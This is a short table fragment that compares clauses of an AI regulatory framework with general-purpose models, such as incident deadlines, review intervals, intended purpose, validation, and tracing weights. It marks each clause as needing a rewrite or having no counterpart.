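| 9.5 Serious incidents | Rewrite | It needs a deadline for cybersecurity breaches |
| 10.2 Review | Rewrite | It needs a fixed interval, required audits and a look ahead to the next models |
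| 8.3.1 Intended purpose | No counterpart | The nearest substitute is a list of supported uses |
| 8.4.2 Validation | No counterpart | Without a specific purpose, there is nothing to validate the model against |
| 9.1.1(c) Tracing versions to customers | No counterpart if the weights are public | The developer cannot know who has a copy |
| 9.3.1 Substantial modification | No counterpart | The definition depends on the intended purpose and the high-risk rules |
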